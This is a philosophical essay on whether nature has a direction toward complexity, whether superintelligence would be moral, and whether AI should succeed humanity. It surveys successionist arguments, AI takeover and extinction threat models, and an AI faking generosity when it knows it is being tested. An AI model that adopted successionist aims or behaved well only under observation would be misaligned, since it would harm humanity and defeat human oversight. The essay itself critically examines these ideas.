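According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases. In the universe as a whole, eventually no differences in temperature or pressure will remain to drive any process. Complexity can still grow in one place if entropy grows more elsewhere. A freezer that turns a kilogram of water at 0°C into ice removes 334,000 joules of heat, which lowers the water's entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin. If the freezer uses 100,000 joules of electricity to do this, it releases 434,000 joules into the kitchen. At 20°C, this raises the kitchen's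 entropy by about 1,480 joules per kelvin. Living things keep themselves organized in the same way, by taking in useful energy and giving off heat.

Total entropy can rise steadily while complexity first grows and then disappears. When someone pours milk into coffee, the two liquids start in separate layers, form intricate swirls for a few seconds, and then mix evenly. The universe may now be in a similar middle stage, when complexity is high.

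In *Brendan Graham Dempsey on Cosmic Teleology and Emergence Vectors*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt and Dempsey both accept this physics but disagree about what it means. Rutt compares living things to the whirlpool in a draining bath, which makes the bath empty faster. He thinks that if nature has any destination, it is the point at which no useful energy remains. Dempsey, a writer who wants to combine something like Teilhard's vision with science, treats entropy as a by-product of growing complexity. Both accounts fit the same observations, and no measurement could show whether entropy or complexity is the purpose.

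Dempsey's evidence includes a measure used by the physicist Eric Chaisson, the energy that flows each second through each kilogram of an object or organism. The figure is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 1.4 for a resting human (100 watts given off by 70 kilograms), and about 14 for a human brain. Stars came before animals, and simple animals before large brains, so the highest figure has risen over time.

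Maximum complexity can rise without a force that pushes all life towards it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began close to the simplest form it could take. Even if descendants are equally likely to become simpler or more complex, some will become much more complex, because there is far more room in that direction. Most organisms have remained bacteria, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors. Similarly, Kurzweil's series of steps would probably appear to accelerate even if nothing had, because people know more about the last thousand years than about a typical thousand years of the Stone Age and divide recent events into more milestones. His figures for the price of computing don't have this problem, but they cover only about a century on one planet.

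Verdon's movement claims more than this, since it says that physics makes greater dissipation likely everywhere. England's theory builds on a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with that of the same process in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process adds to its surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A 170-gram billiard ball rolling at two metres a second has 0.34 joules of energy, which friction turns into heat as the ball stops. At room temperature, ΔS/k is about 8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the heat will turn back into motion and send the ball rolling the other way is therefore about one in e^(8 × 10¹⁹), which is effectively zero.

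England uses this to compare two possible outcomes, A and B, that a system could reach from the same start. In simplified form,

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = E + R + D + V

Each letter stands for an advantage of A over B. E is positive if A is closer to thermal equilibrium, R if the path to A is easier to reverse, D if reaching A dissipates more energy on average, and V if the amount of dissipation varies less from one path to another. Effective accelerationists rely on D. Suppose A is a colony of algae, B is a lifeless pool, and D is 5. If forming the algae takes so many complicated steps that R is −8, and E and V are zero, the total is −3. The algae are then only about 5% as likely as the lifeless pool, although forming them dissipates more energy.

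The blog post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics and tests the broader claim on several examples. In one, a tree and the soil around its roots are inside a barrier that lets only light and heat through. The leaves capture sunlight, and the tree eventually releases all of that energy as heat. Without the tree, the soil would turn the sunlight into heat directly. The dissipation is about the same either way, so it does not favour the tree, which has no room for offspring and will eventually die and rot.

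The same is true of the whole Earth. It receives sunlight from a surface at about 6,000 kelvin and gives off heat from a surface at about 288 kelvin. If it absorbs P watts, it produces entropy at a rate of roughly

P × (1/288 − 1/6,000)

and nothing in this formula depends on whether the energy passes through living things on the way. Life can change the total a little, for example because a dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand. But Mercury receives about 4.6 to 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth and has 0.38 times its radius. In total it receives between two thirds and one and a half times as much, and it has no life. Whether life develops depends on chemistry, temperature and many other details, which are hidden in the other terms of England's equation and which nobody can calculate for a planet.

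England's theory covers systems that receive useful energy from an outside source. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such source, so the theory doesn't support the idea that the universe has a will of its own. Many regions within it do receive energy from outside, and complexity may be likely to grow in some of them. The evidence therefore supports local trends that depend on conditions and will one day end.

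Land's argument depends on competition rather than thermodynamics. Land is right that almost every agent wants more intelligence, but a paperclip maximizer can want it as a means of making paperclips. It can put everything into improving itself for as long as that helps, and make its paperclips later. A patient civilization could likewise keep up with locusts, because remembering another goal takes very few resources. Land's conclusion would hold only if rivals never let anyone stop improving, or if a long contest changed what agents wanted.

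### Whether a direction gives anyone a duty

David Hume observed that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood. If the universe has a will, those deaths were apparently part of it, yet hardly anyone thinks doctors were wrong to try to prevent them. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the same point with the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because he believes the universe wants the nutrients in her body to feed younger organisms.

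Some accelerationists answer that people who fight the universe will lose. But nobody needs to promote an outcome that is certain. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares this to being thrown from an aeroplane, when a person doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. If the outcome is uncertain, people can choose, and they need a reason to prefer it besides its likelihood.

The accelerationists might mean only that those who adapt will survive and those who don't will disappear. That would be advice about self-interest, which could be good for a company deciding whether to use AI but is odd for a species deciding whether to create its replacement. Verdon's movement expects higher forms of intelligence to spread because they have an advantage, and if they do, people who helped build them may not survive.

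Tivy has a more careful argument. We believe that some of our actions and feelings are good, and some process created us with those beliefs. Either that process is good, or our goodness is an accident. Tivy thinks the belief that it is an accident leads to despair. Anyone who accepts this, as he says Yudkowsky does, has to seize control of a meaningless universe to preserve values that arose by chance, and any other agent has just as much reason to do the same for its own values. If we believe instead that the process is good, we can trust that the future will inherit whatever was valuable in us.

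But a good result doesn't need a good cause. A flood that drowns a village can leave behind a fertile valley, which is worth having even if the flood was not. War and death might similarly have been unavoidable in producing people, without being good in themselves. The argument also relies on our moral judgement selectively. The same process gave us the beliefs that love is good and that massacres are bad. If our origins are a reason to trust the first belief, they are equally a reason to trust the second, which counts against the process. And despair doesn't follow from the second answer. Parents who know that evolution explains their love for their children don't love them any less.

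People also draw different practical conclusions from nature's direction. Verdon wants to accelerate. Tivy expects that artificial general intelligence, if it works, will cause human extinction, and thinks it may be prudent to slow the growth of computing power to give the world more time to adapt. He wants developers to keep making AI more careful and open to correction. He objects to creating machines as slaves and thinks the only valid motive for creating a real artificial mind would be love, as for a child, though he adds that his own children are human. People who trust the process can still disagree about whether to hurry it, because delay and caution are as much a part of nature as haste.

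Teilhard can more easily explain why we should follow a direction in nature. If a good God set the direction, believers have a reason to follow it. But that reason comes from God's goodness, so the fossil record alone gives people who doubt that God exists no reason to follow it.

Faggella says that a successor would have more capability and "subsequently" more moral value. The two often go together in animals. A chimpanzee can do more than a snail, and most people think its life matters more. But this may be because it can feel more, and a machine could be far more capable than a chimpanzee without feeling anything. Vox replies to successionists that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who sees value in energy flows that nobody experiences. It doesn't refute Faggella, because if his successor were conscious, its life could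 be valuable to the successor. He and his critics would then disagree about the moral worth of AI successors, and neither could settle that by pointing to a direction in nature.

### What each measure rewards

A superintelligence would pursue its goal much further than evolution or markets have, so someone who likes the results of a little more complexity should ask what the most complex universe would contain.

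The answer depends on how we measure complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A program can print "01" five hundred times with one short instruction, so that text scores very low. A page from a novel scores higher, but spelling, grammar and repeated names still let a program shorten it. A page of random letters scores even higher, because random text almost never has a pattern that a program could use. Of all strings of ones and zeros of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 digits or more. A superintelligence that maximized this measure would replace the text in every library with random characters.

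The other common measures have similar problems:

| What the superintelligence maximizes | What would score very highly |
|---|---|
| Entropy | A thin, uniform gas |
| Order, or the absence of entropy | Motionless matter close to absolute zero |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Random noise |
| Energy flow per kilogram | An explosion |
| Number of descendants | Locusts |

The problem with energy flow as a measure is that it ranks an electric kettle above a human brain. A two-kilowatt kettle that weighs 2.5 kilograms when full uses 800 watts per kilogram, nearly 60 times as much as the brain.

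Effective accelerationists can object that they never proposed to maximize entropy alone. Jezos and bayeslord write in one place of turning free energy into entropy and in another of turning it into "utility" for a greater and smarter civilization. But thermodynamics doesn't define utility, so someone has to decide what is useful and to whom. If the answer is whatever helps civilization to grow, the goal is growth for the sake of more growth. Selection also reduces the variety that Jezos and bayeslord want to maintain, so competition would end in uniformity without a steady supply of new types. In the example with two types of offspring, the faster type's share rises from a half to three quarters, then to nine tenths, until nearly everyone belongs to it.

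They also argue that unconscious superintelligences would lose to conscious ones, because consciousness appears naturally once intelligence is advanced enough. If so, growth would bring conscious life with it. They offer no evidence for this, and competition might instead favour unconscious machines if those needed less computing power. According to a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon has said that a world with less consciousness would have less value. If that is his view, he values consciousness, and energy use is at most a sign of it. A superintelligence with his values should then protect consciousness even where another use of the same energy would produce entropy faster.

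Defenders of potentia instead reply that it means the continuing growth of many kinds of life and ability, including kinds nobody has thought of, in a way that respects the individuals involved. They don't see it as a single quantity that someone could increase without limit. On this reading, Faggella is asking what sort of process should shape the future, and a universe of noise or gas would clearly be a failure.

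This answers the objection about extremes, but potentia then gives much less guidance. Suppose one successor is likely to survive for a trillion years but has only a few kinds of experience, while another has thousands of kinds but will probably die out within a million years. Someone has to judge which has more potentia, and they can't work that out from physics or the history of life. A rule that growth must respect individuals is more helpful, but it comes from human morality, and evolution has never worked that way. The more defenders refine potentia to include only things worth having, the more their successor resembles one that a thoughtful human would choose anyway.

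### When spent energy is the achievement

These views also differ from Bostrom's on what counts as waste. Bostrom considers a star shining on empty space a loss because its energy could have supported happy lives. On a view that values dissipation for its own sake, the goal is to use up energy, so energy is wasted when it stays stored.

A shell that completely surrounds a star like the Sun and gives off heat at 300 kelvin could consist of computers that run happy lives. On Bostrom's figures from 2003, it could support 10²⁵ people at once. The shell could instead consist of black dust. Either shell would absorb light from a surface at about 6,000 kelvin and release the same energy as heat at a twentieth of that temperature, raising the outgoing entropy about twentyfold. Someone who cares only about dissipation therefore has no reason to prefer the shell with people in it, and should prefer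 the dust if it is quicker to spread.

The same standard reverses several judgements about competition. Hanson's frontier colonists, who use up nearly everything they produce, would count as a success, although they are a disaster for anyone who wanted to live on those resources. The civilizations that Sandberg and colleagues imagine saving their energy for a colder universe would rank among the worst. A paperclip maximizer would rank well, since its factories would give off a great deal of heat.

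Few of the people who talk about nature's direction would accept all this. Kurzweil is close to Bostrom here, because he wants intelligence to fill matter that is now idle and would see a shell of dust as a missed opportunity. His goal also depends on what fills the universe. An intelligence that turned every galaxy into computers to calculate pi would still count as intelligence, but it wouldn't bring the beauty and love he expects. Dempsey's description of entropy as exhaust allows the same judgement as Bostrom's, since drivers who care about the journey would prefer to make it with less exhaust.

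### Whether a superintelligence would find the good by itself

Someone who gives up on measuring nature's direction might still hope that a superintelligence would discover what is truly good and do it. If it did, designers would not need to choose between human wishes, complexity and potentia, because the machine would correct any mistake they made.

The hope depends on all three of Häggström's contested claims: that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence could learn them, and that it would then have to act on them. Someone who gives the first claim a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of all three at 12.5%. A teleological superintelligence also requires the moral truth to favour growing complexity or energy use. If that too has a 50% chance given the other three, the overall chance falls to about 6%. These numbers are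 only illustrative, but people who find each claim plausible can easily overlook how many claims the hope requires.

The second claim is less safe than it may look, because even a superintelligence, which would reason much better than we do, would have to start from premises. Mathematicians can work out the consequences of Euclid's axioms, under which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, or of other axioms under which they don't. Greater intelligence helps equally with both systems, and physicists can then measure which geometry fits actual space. But nobody knows of a measurement that would decide between a moral theory that starts from the claim that only pleasure is good and one that starts from the claim that people should get what they want. A superintelligence could rule out moral theories that contain contradictions or factual errors and still be left with several consistent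 ones.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines two arguments that a superintelligence must have good goals. One, which resembles Müller and Cannon's, is that a machine that surpasses us in general must also surpass us in ethics. Dung replies that this misunderstands the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals but places no limit on a superintelligence's abilities. A superintelligence could be the best moral reasoner that has ever existed and use this skill to pursue other goals. A successful con artist often understands what his victims value, how badly they will be hurt and why other people would condemn him, and he uses this knowledge to steal from them.

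The second argument is that a superintelligence would learn the moral truths and would therefore want to act on them. It relies on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung thinks this misreads internalism, which sets a condition for a thought to count as a genuine moral judgement but doesn't imply that every intelligent agent must make such judgements. Suppose a machine knows how much an act would hurt, that the victims would object, and that every wise human would call it wrong, but is unmoved. An internalist can conclude that the machine hasn't really judged the act to be wrong, but that wouldn't make the victims any safer.

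Someone could avoid this by defining high intelligence to include caring about moral truth, but that wouldn't stop engineers from building a machine that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion without caring about it. Such a machine would be just as dangerous even if it didn't count as superintelligent under that definition. Dung adds that the way developers train AI gives further reason to expect that a very capable system could have bad goals.

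Selection can't fill the gap either. Tivy concludes that the orthogonality thesis is false because all other values are unstable and every agent will eventually learn from reality which values work. Even if he is right, the values that work are those that help their holders survive and multiply. Farming worked in this sense, although early farmers were worse off for it.

Designers could instead try to build a superintelligence whose final goal is to find out what is right and do it. It would be motivated to do right from the start and would need intelligence only to learn the details. But that motivation would come from its designers, who would have to build it in as reliably as any other goal. They would also have trouble telling whether they had succeeded. If the machine said that humanity should die out to make room for something better, it might have discovered a moral truth that people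 were too limited to see, or it might have a badly specified goal and be good at arguing for it. People who had agreed in advance to accept its conclusions would accept this one even if it came from a badly specified goal.

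## What a future without human control would be worth

People who distrust a superintelligence that recommends replacing humanity still need to know what such a future would be worth. Successionism, a term coined by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, is the view that AI may or should replace humans as those who steer the future, or as those whose experience gives it value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such ideas as gradually gaining momentum, and mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to start a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. Sam Altman takes the opposite position in public, saying that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them" (quoted in Torres, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026).

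### Who steers and who feels

A distinction from 2026 splits successionism into two claims. The claim about control is that AIs should steer the future and human judgement should not. The claim about experience is that a universe in which only AIs felt anything could be as good as a human one, or better. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, which leaves four possible futures:

| | People go on living | Only AIs remain |
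|---|---|---|
| Humans decide | People keep the final say and use AI as a tool | People choose to have no more children and leave the world to AIs |
| AIs decide | An AI government looks after people | AIs run the universe for themselves |

Control also comes in degrees. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that a democratic government is mostly in power, but that even the government of North Korea falls well short of absolute power. Someone might want AI officials because nobody could bribe them, and still want voters to be able to dismiss them. Extinction is all or nothing, and nobody could reverse it if the claim about experience turned out to be false.

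### Shiller's case for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humanity should eventually arrange its own extinction. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, write novels and feel joy. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out our own failings. We age, hold arbitrary prejudices and treat one another cruelly because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and a designer would have no reason to copy these failings.

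Shiller's moral premise starts from the widely shared view that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for a modest economic gain, even though the people who suffer most would not have been born if we had chosen otherwise. We therefore have a reason not to make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves, whoever ends up living in it. Shiller argues that we have a similar reason to make the future much better if it requires only a small sacrifice from us. Both choices are between different populations with different levels of well-being, and he finds no good way to argue that making the future worse is wrong but declining to make it better is not.

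If artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans while using fewer resources, the premise implies that we should give them the resources. Shiller compares this to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, and says it should not matter if that child is made of silicon.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he does not think anyone should be barred from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or just the good and decent thing to do. Humanity could shrink gradually, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to zero in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

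He considers the objection that human lives owe some of their depth to our imperfections. He answers that designers could make artificial creatures imperfect too, and give them obstacles they might fail to overcome.

*Eigenism* (2026) objects to the arithmetic, arguing that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to the community. Trillions of nearly identical contented AIs would have to share the credit for whatever they had in common, so adding more of them would add very little value. This would count against filling the world with copies, but Shiller's successors could be as varied as people are. The view also has the unwelcome consequence that the agony of a million nearly identical minds would apparently count for little more than the agony of one.

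A better reply is that replacing humans would free very few resources. Shiller is writing about one planet, where land and energy that support a human can't also support a machine. If the artificial creatures could settle the rest of the reachable universe, human extinction would give them only one more star. Shiller could answer that extinction would also prevent the misery in future human lives, and he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth for a similar reason. But people who could design minds free of disease and cruelty could probably do a good deal to reduce both among humans.

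### Artificial children

The comparison with parents also raises the question of what parents may choose for their children. In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) agrees that Savulescu's principle could apply to machines, since it doesn't distinguish between people by what they are made of. But he thinks we should prevent machines from becoming people if we can't hope to influence their values through education.

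A human baby needs years of care and becomes attached to those who provide it. A machine that could look after itself from its first day might regard its makers as strangers and consider eliminating us a worthy goal. Engineers could avoid this by programming it to be loyal, but Balistreri thinks that would wrong the machine by taking away its chance to choose its own life. Education doesn't do this, because a child can later question and reject what it has learned. He suggests letting artificial children grow up gradually, by moving their memories into increasingly adult bodies.

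This is a problem for Shiller, whose successors would be caring and loyal by design. If Balistreri is right, it would be wrong to design in the traits that would make replacement safe, and we can't rely on successors developing them otherwise. Shiller could reply that nobody chooses their temperament. Human children inherit theirs through a process that isn't directed at their welfare, and a kind disposition seems no worse if someone designed it. This reply is more convincing for a general disposition to kindness than for a desire to serve.

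Artificial children might be worth having even if humans stayed. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that they could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because much of what we do has a point only if human-like lives continue after we die. This gives us a reason to create successors, but it doesn't give us a reason to disappear.

### Rees and Sutton

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian evolution and minds that design their own successors. Faggella writes in *Martin Rees*, a summary of their interview, that Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing our species. The episode's title adds the condition that we should step aside if the AIs are conscious.

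That condition is necessary but may not be enough. A conscious being can be miserable or make others miserable, and most people would rather leave no successors than leave a galaxy to a conscious tyrant. Rees's hope for diversity is also no reason to exclude humans from it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, argues that succession is more or less inevitable. In talks and interviews since 2023, he has reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will in time gain the most power. He encourages people to welcome this as parents welcome their children's achievements, and he allows that the successors might be enhanced humans rather than machines.

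Sutton's first step is the easiest to challenge, because a treaty or a singleton might stop a development that no country could stop alone. And even if succession were certain, that would not make it good. His comparison with children may be more persuasive than his prediction. Parents don't usually insist on controlling their children's lives forever, as a civilization would if it never let its creations make a decision. But parents also try to raise children they can trust before handing over the family business.

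*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why such arguments might spread whether or not they are sound. People find the dangers of AI painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that replacement by AI would be heroic or can't be avoided. This is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Successors are easiest to justify if humanity is about to die out anyway, because even successors worth less than a thriving humanity might be much better than nothing. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. But if a slow disaster such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses threatened to kill everyone, they would favor building artificial heirs to preserve some of what was valuable in us.

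### Whether humans would do much better

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that for people who want as much well-being as possible, a future under unaligned AIs might contain about as much value as one under humans. Unaligned AIs are those whose goals are not what humans want. Most people spend their money on themselves, their families and their particular interests rather than on creating the greatest total happiness, and they would probably do the same with galaxies. AIs that run a complex economy might well be conscious and have preferences of their own, and if they learn from human writing, their goals may not be completely foreign to us.

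The argument shows that it is unfair to compare a wise and generous humanity with a paperclip maximizer, since real people run factory farms. MacAskill's estimate that a surviving civilization would achieve only 5% to 10% of the best feasible value also suggests that the value humans would create may not be hard to match.

Barnett's conclusion depends heavily, though, on what a small minority would do. Suppose that humans spend 99% of their resources on ordinary purposes, which create one unit of value for every unit of resources. They spend the remaining 1% on deliberately creating the best lives they can, and this is a thousand times as effective. From 100 units of resources they get

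99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,099

units of value. AIs that spent everything on ordinary purposes would get 100, or about 9% as much. If AIs spent even half a percent on creating the best possible lives, they would get 599.5, or about 55% as much. Barnett therefore needs AIs to be about as altruistic as humans, and not just about as selfish. AIs that learned from people might be, but nobody has shown it. His argument also considers only total well-being, so someone who objects to losing control of the future, or to a violent takeover, could accept the numbers and still object.

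### How fragile value is

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that unaligned AIs would do far worse. He claims that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth, because losing even one value could ruin it. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. One that cared about happiness but not about contact with reality might keep everyone in pleasant illusions. One that didn't value consciousness might build a flourishing civilization in which nobody felt anything.

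The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), part of the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for it concerns two goals that agree in ordinary circumstances but favor very different outcomes when pursued to the extreme. A powerful optimizer would pursue its goal to the extreme. If that goal were slightly wrong, the outcome that scored highest on it might do about as well on the right goal as a random arrangement of matter, which would make it worthless.

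Carlsmith points out that the argument is not conclusive, since someone would have to explain when and why the two goals diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are special cases because they remove a whole ingredient of a good life, whereas an AI's values might include all the ingredients in slightly different proportions.

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument also applies to human beings, whose values differ from one another's. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life inside a convincing illusion, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while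 negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians who disagreed slightly about which pleasure is best might regard each other's universes as worthless.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people, if given control of the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips. He rejects the view that tiny differences in values are enough to ruin everything. If they were, nobody could safely trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves, because a good book or a new love affair might change their values a little. But anyone who agrees with him needs to explain why small differences matter less among humans, and then check whether the explanation also applies to some AIs. If reflection brings people's values together, it might bring some AIs' values closer to ours too. If people can be content with enough and share the rest, engineers might be able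 to build AIs that can as well.

Yudkowsky can reply that the differences between humans and AIs are much larger than those among humans, who have similar bodies and genes and grow up in similar ways. He also argues that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but don't correct a goal that produced the right behaviour in training and would produce the wrong behaviour elsewhere. This is a strong reason to expect a larger gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap can be before the future is no longer good.

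### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

A successor that felt nothing could be polite, scientifically curious and very interested in art, and its civilization might still be worth nothing to anyone. Competition could even favour successors that feel nothing.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks most superintelligences would probably be highly capable without feeling anything. He gives the example of an imaginary time machine that carries out random actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips and, if it isn't, resets time and tries again. Anyone inside the final timeline would see a series of brilliant moves overcoming obstacles to making paperclips, but the machine has no thoughts, let alone feelings. It is impossible to build, but the example shows that very effective behaviour doesn't logically require conscious experience.

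Soares suspects that human consciousness depends on accidents of our evolution. He has put the chance at about 90% that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. Even if every one of them were conscious in the remaining 10% of cases, the chance that a randomly chosen one was conscious would be less than

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

or just under 11%. He bases this on his own incomplete theory of consciousness, so other people have little reason to adopt his number.

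In a footnote, Shiller gives the main argument that machines could have experiences. If the activity of neurons controls everything we do, and artificial parts can perform the same functions, then we could build creatures that act as we do for similar reasons. We infer that animals have experiences because their behaviour and the processes behind it resemble ours, and we should apply the same test to machines. The argument is strongest for a machine that copies the organization of a brain, and much weaker for one that produces similar behaviour in a different way. Shiller himself considers it debatable whether artificial minds would have experiences.

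The uncertainty is a reason to wait. Humanity could keep control until it understood consciousness better, then hand over more if the findings favoured doing so, but it could not correct a mistake after dying out. Lavazza and Vilaça are less strict about consciousness. They ask that our heirs be at least sentient or rational, and suggest that heirs without consciousness could still preserve human knowledge and skills for any aliens who came to Earth.

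### Whether people may simply prefer their own kind

Some opponents of successionism refuse to argue over who would use the universe best. A family doesn't have to give its house to another family that would enjoy it more, and parents don't love their daughter because she is better than every other possible child. On this view, people can want humanity to continue because they belong to it, without having to prove that humans are better than anything a designer could invent.

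This principle protects people from having to justify their existence by how efficiently they turn resources into well-being, a protection that Shiller's argument neglects. Without it, each of us could be asked to make way for someone happier. But if everyone may pursue their own attachments without proving them best, so may an AI, and so may engineers who are fond of the AI they are building. When those attachments conflict, the principle doesn't settle who should win, except perhaps by favouring whoever already has the resources. That might entitle humans to keep the Earth, but it is harder to see how it could entitle them to 20 billion galaxies that no human has ever visited.

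It is also unclear who counts as our own kind. People 10,000 years from now may have redesigned their bodies and rejected nearly everything we believe. People today can feel differently about those descendants without being mistaken about the facts. Some feel no closer to them than to an AI trained on human books, while others feel much closer to them because they are linked to us by generations of parents and children.

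### Christiano and Carlsmith on what to do instead

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a middle position in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He asked which AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs we could be content to hand the world to even though they did not share our goals. He separated this from the question of whether an AI deserves moral consideration. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment, as a stranger does, without being a good successor.

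Christiano thought people were too ready to imagine AIs as children who would fill space with their own strange kind of art. He suggested it would be just as realistic to compare them to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. But he did not rule out good successors. A civilization that evolved inside a simulation might resemble us about as closely as aliens would, and we might treat it generously because we would want others in our position to do the same for us. He suggested looking for one that would hand over control to a suitable successor. If people could identify such an AI, they would have a fallback if they failed to build an aligned one.

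Anyone who built the proposed simulation would have to create a whole world of beings who might suffer, and an AI that knew about the test could pretend to be generous. But the proposal has the advantage of replacing a general feeling for or against machines with a question about what a particular machine would do.

Carlsmith is wary even of asking how much we would like a universe that one agent had remade to its exact taste. Almost nobody would meet that standard, and using it encourages each side to grab power before the other does. People mostly manage their differences by dividing power, respecting boundaries and tolerating neighbours whose idea of a perfect world would horrify them. He asks how far these habits could extend to AIs. He recognizes that they can't help against an AI strong enough to ignore everyone else, but they allow for futures in which humans share control instead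 of keeping all of it or losing it.

*Eigenism* also favours sharing the future, but would restrict the autonomy of AIs until they had become part of human society. This restriction would be easier to enforce on systems that were not yet superintelligent.

### Soares's odds

Soares does not object to non-human successors as such. He expects the best future to be unrecognizably strange, and he would be glad if people eventually improved their own minds beyond recognition or even replaced themselves with new minds. In a 2022 essay, he described how good he expects the future to be depending on who builds it.

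He considered first what humans would do if they never built superintelligence and neither aliens nor an alien AI interfered. His odds, converted into percentages, are:

| Outcome | What it means | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but as good as a universe full of glorious human civilizations | 68% |
| Pretty good | As good as a universe full of fairly happy people from 2022 | 3% |
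| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with many conscious beings | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | About 0% |

Soares estimates that without superintelligence, there is a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower humans, a 30% chance that an AI that had escaped its alien makers would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. The chance of humans reaching a strong utopia on their own would then fall to about 3%.

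In his view, humans with an aligned superintelligence would do far better than unassisted humans. A random alien species with one would do far worse than unassisted humans, but still much better than an empty universe. He ranks misaligned AI last because he expects it to kill everyone and turn the reachable universe into something like tiny molecular squiggles. He ranks aliens higher because evolution might have given them families, friendships and societies, while an AI would get its goals as a by-product of training for intelligence.

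Soares calls these numbers rough and unstable, and he derived none of them from a model. His ranking of aliens above AIs is especially open to doubt, because today's language models learn from a huge amount of human writing and aliens would have learned from none. Soares would answer that a system can learn to predict human values without adopting them. The comparison therefore depends on whether learning from human writing or having a similar evolutionary history does more to give a mind goals like ours.

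### Worse than an empty universe

An unaligned future could also be worse than no future. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

One scoring system gives a mostly happy life +1, never existing 0 and a mostly unhappy life −1. If unhappy people outnumber happy ones at some time, the total score for that time is below zero, and an empty universe would have been better. This might be a temporary stage on the way to a happier future. In the worst case, unhappy lives would outnumber happy ones over the whole of history.

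A future can contain astronomical suffering even if its total welfare is positive. Suppose that 10³¹ people are alive and all but one in a million are happy. The other 10²⁵ are miserable, and they number around 100 trillion times as many as all the humans who have ever lived. A classical utilitarian might accept this because the happiness outweighs the misery, but someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer an empty universe.

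Such outcomes could arise without any superintelligence. Bostrom has pointed out that competition might favour anxious or unhappy workers if they turned out to be the most productive. Sotala and Gloor add that people could also use technology directly for cruelty. They might keep criminals alive to punish them for ever, or play war games in simulated worlds whose characters could feel their injuries. A player of today's games may kill thousands of characters, so the victims could greatly outnumber the players. A superintelligence with good goals could prevent all this if it became a singleton, which is one reason permanently giving up superintelligence would not be safe either.

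A superintelligence could also cause suffering while pursuing other aims. Pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour effectively, and a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. It might not give them joy. According to one theory of emotion, fear and disgust prompt specific responses, while joy encourages play and exploration, which gradually build up skills and friendships. Workers already supplied with everything they needed for their tasks might not have to develop these, though fear could still be useful for directing them.

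A superintelligence might also simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, study how they react to various situations, and then delete them. Simulating the history of life on Earth could repeat the suffering of countless animals. And a superintelligence could extort resources from others by threatening to torture simulated minds they cared about.
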